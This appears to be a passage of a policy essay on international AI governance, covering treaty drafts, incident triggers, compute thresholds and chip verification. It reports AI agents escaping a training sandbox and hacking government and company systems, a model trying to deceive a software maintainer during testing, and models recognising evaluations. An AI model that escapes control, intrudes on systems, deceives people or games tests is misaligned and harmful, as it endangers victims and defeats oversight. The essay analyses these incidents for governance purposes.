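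Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". They reply to these objections that preparing is prudent even if no crisis comes, and that it costs little compared with the harm at stake. Suppose a large AI disaster has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and the world could recover from four in five such disasters. Suppose also that a finished draft raises the chance of a good agreement afterwards from 20% to 50%, and that such an agreement is worth 100 units. The draft is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 7.2 units, easily enough to cover the salaries of the diplomats who write it.

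The draft could still do harm if governments treated it as a reason to wait. An agreement made in time to prevent the disaster might be worth 200, so the gain from the draft disappears if it lowers the chance of such an agreement by 3.6 percentage points. (All these numbers are invented.) The danger seems modest because governments can also adopt a good draft early, as they did at Kigali. It would grow if leaders came to believe that nothing is possible before a catastrophe, so overstating the first premise can do damage.

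### Drafts, triggers and emergency powers

Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty texts with a fixed core and interchangeable parts, so that negotiators can adapt them to a biological attack, a financial crash or a loss of control over AI. States would agree on the main duties and the wording in advance and leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later.

This is hard to reconcile with their first premise. If rivalry prevents agreement on duties, it will also prevent agreement on a draft of those duties, and the postponed questions are the ones most likely to divide governments in an emergency. But a draft can be useful without everyone's approval. One group of governments could write it and keep it up to date, as with the HFC draft. Scholars have already published several draft AI treaties, so the main thing missing is a government willing to propose one.

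Leaders under pressure also find reasons to delay, and agreed triggers would help with that. The paper recommends "red lines" that activate set procedures, including national emergency powers. OpenAI's August pause is modest evidence that triggers can work. Early tests had suggested that its Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, and EdexLive reports this as one of two developments behind the pause. But OpenAI had set that threshold itself and could have changed it.

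The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that in the September escape, a human reviewer acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. Delays between governments would be longer. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian portal on 18 June, and the public learned of it on 24 September, when the prime minister complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Google's models broke into three companies in May, and Google confirmed this four months later, after a newspaper asked. A treaty triggered by serious incidents would have responded to both cases three or four months late, so a legal duty to report such incidents has to come first.

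Investigators also need to know whose agent did what. The Associated Press reports that Transluce, an independent evaluator, found apparent hacking attempts on a Canadian government website but couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigation teams, which would cost little and could keep a dispute over blame from paralysing governments, as one did during the pandemic.

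The paper favours giving crisis powers to AI safety institutes because they employ technical experts and already work with developers. The institutes would need a new mandate to demand data and impose temporary restrictions. They would also need outside oversight, because an institute that runs risky tests shouldn't be the only body investigating what went wrong in them. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had tried to deceive a real software maintainer while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

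National institutes need these powers at home before they can use them together. According to an article in IPS Journal, bank supervisors cooperate well in Basel partly because they have similar jobs and similar powers, whereas few countries have an AI ministry and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. A legislature can change that without Washington's or Beijing's consent. Britain founded the first AI safety institute in 2023, and the government elected the next year promised to regulate frontier model development, but in August 2026 GlobalCapital found no AI bill going through Parliament.

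## Speed, generality and measurement

Even if governments gave their AI institutes every power they need, the older agreements might still suit AI poorly. AI changes faster than the climate or the banking system, one model has more uses than any refrigerant, and nobody can measure its danger in a standard unit, as emissions are measured in tonnes.

### From text to force

| Agreement | First agreed text | In force | Time between |
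|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 22 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months |
| Basel III | December 2010 | In full in about a third of member jurisdictions by September 2025 | Nearly 15 years, and unfinished |

The table leaves out the time spent negotiating. Governments started work on the Paris Agreement in 2011, and it took effect quickly once adopted because it required little of them.

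In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath test, and the best AI model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* That rise took 14 months, while governments needed 11 months just to bring the Paris Agreement into force after adopting it.

Progress has also sped up. The best score on Epoch's index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that progress is now about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times,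 so the size of the speed-up is very uncertain.

All such figures need careful interpretation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree always means the same amount of extra heat. A model that scores 97.6% is not twenty times as capable as one that scores 5%. But the objection about speed depends only on dates. A treaty that used Tier 4 scores to identify dangerous models would have needed a new test before most parliaments had voted on the treaty.

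Regulators therefore face a problem that Chesterman traces to the scholar David Collingridge. Early rules are easy to impose, but regulators don't yet know what the technology will do. If they wait, they learn more, but change becomes harder. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see California's frontier AI law as one way out, because it makes developers publish their safety practices and the evidence for them. Legislators can then use this information when they write the next law. A single willing legislature can act within months. California's law took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*.

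### Who may change a number

International bodies can be quick too, once governments give them the power. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten a limit by vote, and the FATF, which sets the rules on money laundering, has revised its standards within weeks. The council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that can't comply may give notice and opt out. The International Maritime Organization updates its ship-safety rules in a similar way, but objections from just over a third of members, or from members with half the merchant tonnage, block a change. Both procedures count silence as consent, so slow governments don't hold up the rest.

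The European Union already has such a power for AI. The European Commission can change the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states then have a few months to object, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief governments on an update to the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the following April it still hadn't committed to one, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Others, including Anthropic, have since argued for a lower one in American law. The Commission had a fast procedure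 for making the change, so the delay probably came from deciding how to use it and from companies' wish for stable rules.

The speed of AI development is a strong reason not to write technical numbers into a treaty, but a weaker reason not to have a treaty at all, provided its members agree on what the numbers are for.

### One model in a clinic, a bank and an army

The same AI model can help a doctor read a scan, a bank check its software and an army choose targets. Lawyers call a technology dual-use if it serves both civilian and military purposes, and AI is dual-use to an unusual degree.

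CFCs also had many uses, but industry found substitutes for nearly all of them, and the ozone treaty's members made temporary exceptions for a few, such as asthma inhalers. A developer can't replace a dangerous model with a harmless one in the same way, because the dangerous ability is often the useful one, such as finding flaws in software.

Money is as general as AI, since a dollar can buy medicine or a missile. The FATF sets rules for the institutions that move money rather than trying to sort good dollars from bad ones. Banks are easy to recognise because each has a licence, an address and accounts. Generality alone therefore doesn't make something ungovernable, provided there is something suitable to regulate. Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, doubts that governments can ban AI techniques, since many are dual-use and others don't correspond to any clear harm. He would rather regulate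 capabilities.

Consider a hard case. A company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its weights. A small firm abroad retrains the model with another 10²² operations so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and sells it as a hacking tool. A customer in a third country uses it to attack a hospital. (The case is invented, but each step is possible.)

Rules for models would cover the original model, at least in Europe. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the EU exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. The developer would have to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The small firm would probably not have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a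 third of the original training compute, and this firm used a two-thousandth.

Rules for developers would also not cover the small firm. California's strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such rules are better suited to what a large company does internally before it has a product, such as the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

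Rules on how AI is used work well for medicine, where regulators already approve devices and license doctors. They would also cover the attack on the hospital, which is a crime nearly everywhere, but they help the hospital only if the police can find the attacker and his government will hand him over. Such rules also tend to exempt armies. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes.

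An advantage of rules for chips is that they can apply whatever the owner intends, so they could also cover a military project. A modern AI chip does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the original training run would occupy 10,000 chips for about two months, which is hard to hide. But the retraining would take 32 chips nine days, and no plausible licensing scheme would cover so few.

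In this case, the harm is easiest to prevent before the original developer publishes the weights. A useful safety test at that stage would include trying to retrain the model, since somebody else will surely try. Requiring such a test is a fairly narrow duty that governments could agree on even if they regulate medicine and commerce quite differently. But strict tests would leave users with fewer published models to choose from. Foreign users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had good reason to want weights that nobody could switch off.

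### What an inspector can count

Outsiders can estimate most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, since each tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned. Measuring bank capital takes more judgement, and the weights that banks give to risky loans can be disputed, but an auditor can at least start from the accounts.

An inspector can count some things in AI as well. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days at the speed given above, they perform

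10,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The developer's records should show a similar figure. The electricity supply offers another check, since 10,000 such chips and their cooling use about 14 megawatts.

None of this measures how capable the model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computing power in its first stage of training than its predecessor did. Developers increasingly improve a model after that stage through trial and error (reinforcement learning).

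In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. Companies would promise not to go below a common limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve and found the measure excellent for research but flawed as a limit.

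Anthropic's data show that a limit on pretraining loss would miss some differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could bring risks of its own.

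A company could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, and would include it among other measures.

Safety is even harder to measure, because no test can certify a model as safe. American states have mostly avoided trying to measure it. California, New York and Illinois rely instead on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A regulator can check that a company published a framework and followed it without knowing whether its model is safe, much as a climate official can check that a country submitted its pledge.

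### How a compute threshold wears away

Training compute has become the usual legal test because officials can count it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated in December 2025 that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, after t years it takes

C ÷ 6ᵗ.

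| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed to train it in 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 36,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 170 |

If a model just reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable model would need less than 3% of that compute in two years. Over five years, the interval between Paris pledges, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 8,000. The trend may not last that long, and methods that save compute on one type of model may not work on another. But even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, it would drop by about 90% in two years.

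Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital. California's law uses that number to define a frontier model. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

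At sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress, so Anthropic's number would need cutting again by the autumn of 2027. The technology investor David Sacks objects that the draft American bill using that number would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A revenue floor like California's could protect start-ups for a while, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

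Both sides have a point, because people want a threshold to serve two purposes. A threshold meant to single out the few leading developers has to rise as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford a large training run, while one meant to cover every model that could do a certain kind of harm has to fall as methods improve. A fixed number serves both purposes less well every year. A treaty could use two numbers and revise each on its own schedule, but the falling one would eventually cover university laboratories, and governments would then need some other test of danger.

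The erosion also makes cheating easier. An observer would probably notice a secret data centre with 36,000 chips, but one with 1,000 would use about 1.4 megawatts, little enough to pass for an ordinary industrial building. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so its largest may well have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guessed that even with the newest methods, a developer would need about that much to match Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models. If he is right, monitoring large data centres remains useful for the most capable systems, at least until methods improve again.

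### Checking a rival's data centres

A falling threshold is useful only if governments can tell who has crossed it. Researchers have made progress, and the easiest part is locating chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper from September 2026, examines checks that exporters could start soon. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre, or ask an owner at short notice to return some of the chips. An owner who had secretly passed them on would struggle to produce them. These checks detect violations but don't punish anyone. The paper recommends using export controls to practise for wider agreements.

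*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply China with restricted chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. An agreement might allow companies to run existing models but not to train large new ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would tell the two activities apart, and warns that a user could disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Reinforcement learning will probably make the two harder to distinguish, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

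Rivals also face the problem that neither will trust a monitoring chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording and fingerprinting the data that enter and leave a group of chips. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data change. An inspector who holds the fingerprints can later ask for part of the original data and check that nobody has altered it.

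Governments could also start site inspections now without any technical barrier, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but inspections take a lot of staff and show only what is happening on the day. Nobody can yet provide the highest level of assurance, which would combine surprise visits, constant monitoring and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews hardware-based ways to verify and enforce agreements, but it leaves out consumer graphics chips and any legal or political resistance to inspection. Consumer chips become more important as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Political resistance may be the bigger obstacle, since neither China nor the United States is likely to welcome foreign inspectors.

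Even complete knowledge of every chip would not keep the threshold effective, because research keeps reducing the computing power that training requires. To slow this, an agreement would have to limit what researchers may work on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers rules on training data, such as a cap on the share written by AI. It acknowledges that negotiators may find it difficult to define a forbidden improvement. Inspectors would also have more trouble finding a better training method, which may fit in an email, than a warehouse of chips.

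Governments will therefore also need to test models directly, and in Europe they have begun to acquire the powers to do so. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and security. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes basing limits on development on a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much of the work on new models AI does, with outside evaluators inside the companies to check. These measures are closer to what governments worry about than any count of computing operations, but they rely on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

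### Few developers and few chip factories

AI should be much easier to govern than carbon in one respect, because far fewer actors are involved. A climate treaty has to influence hundreds of millions of drivers, farmers and factory owners, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model. Those companies depend on chips from a supply chain with even fewer firms at its narrowest points. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, a far larger share than any two countries have of carbon emissions. An agreement could begin with two governments and perhaps a dozen developers.

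International AI governance might even begin with one country. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from and would be delayed by about six months too. A limit on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because China is short of chips. On this view, the United States could regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China.

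The estimate is uncertain, and relying on it for long would be unwise because China is building up its own chip industry. But it is a good answer to people who assume that any American restraint gives China the lead. It also weakens the comparison with climate, where one country's emissions cuts don't limit another's emissions.

Having so few actors also has drawbacks. When two governments matter this much, either can ruin an agreement by refusing to join, and a handful of very rich companies can lobby more easily than millions of drivers can. The advantage of having few actors is also temporary. If 170 chips can do three years from now what takes 36,000 today, a treaty that needs a dozen signatories now will need many more by then, including companies that don't yet exist.
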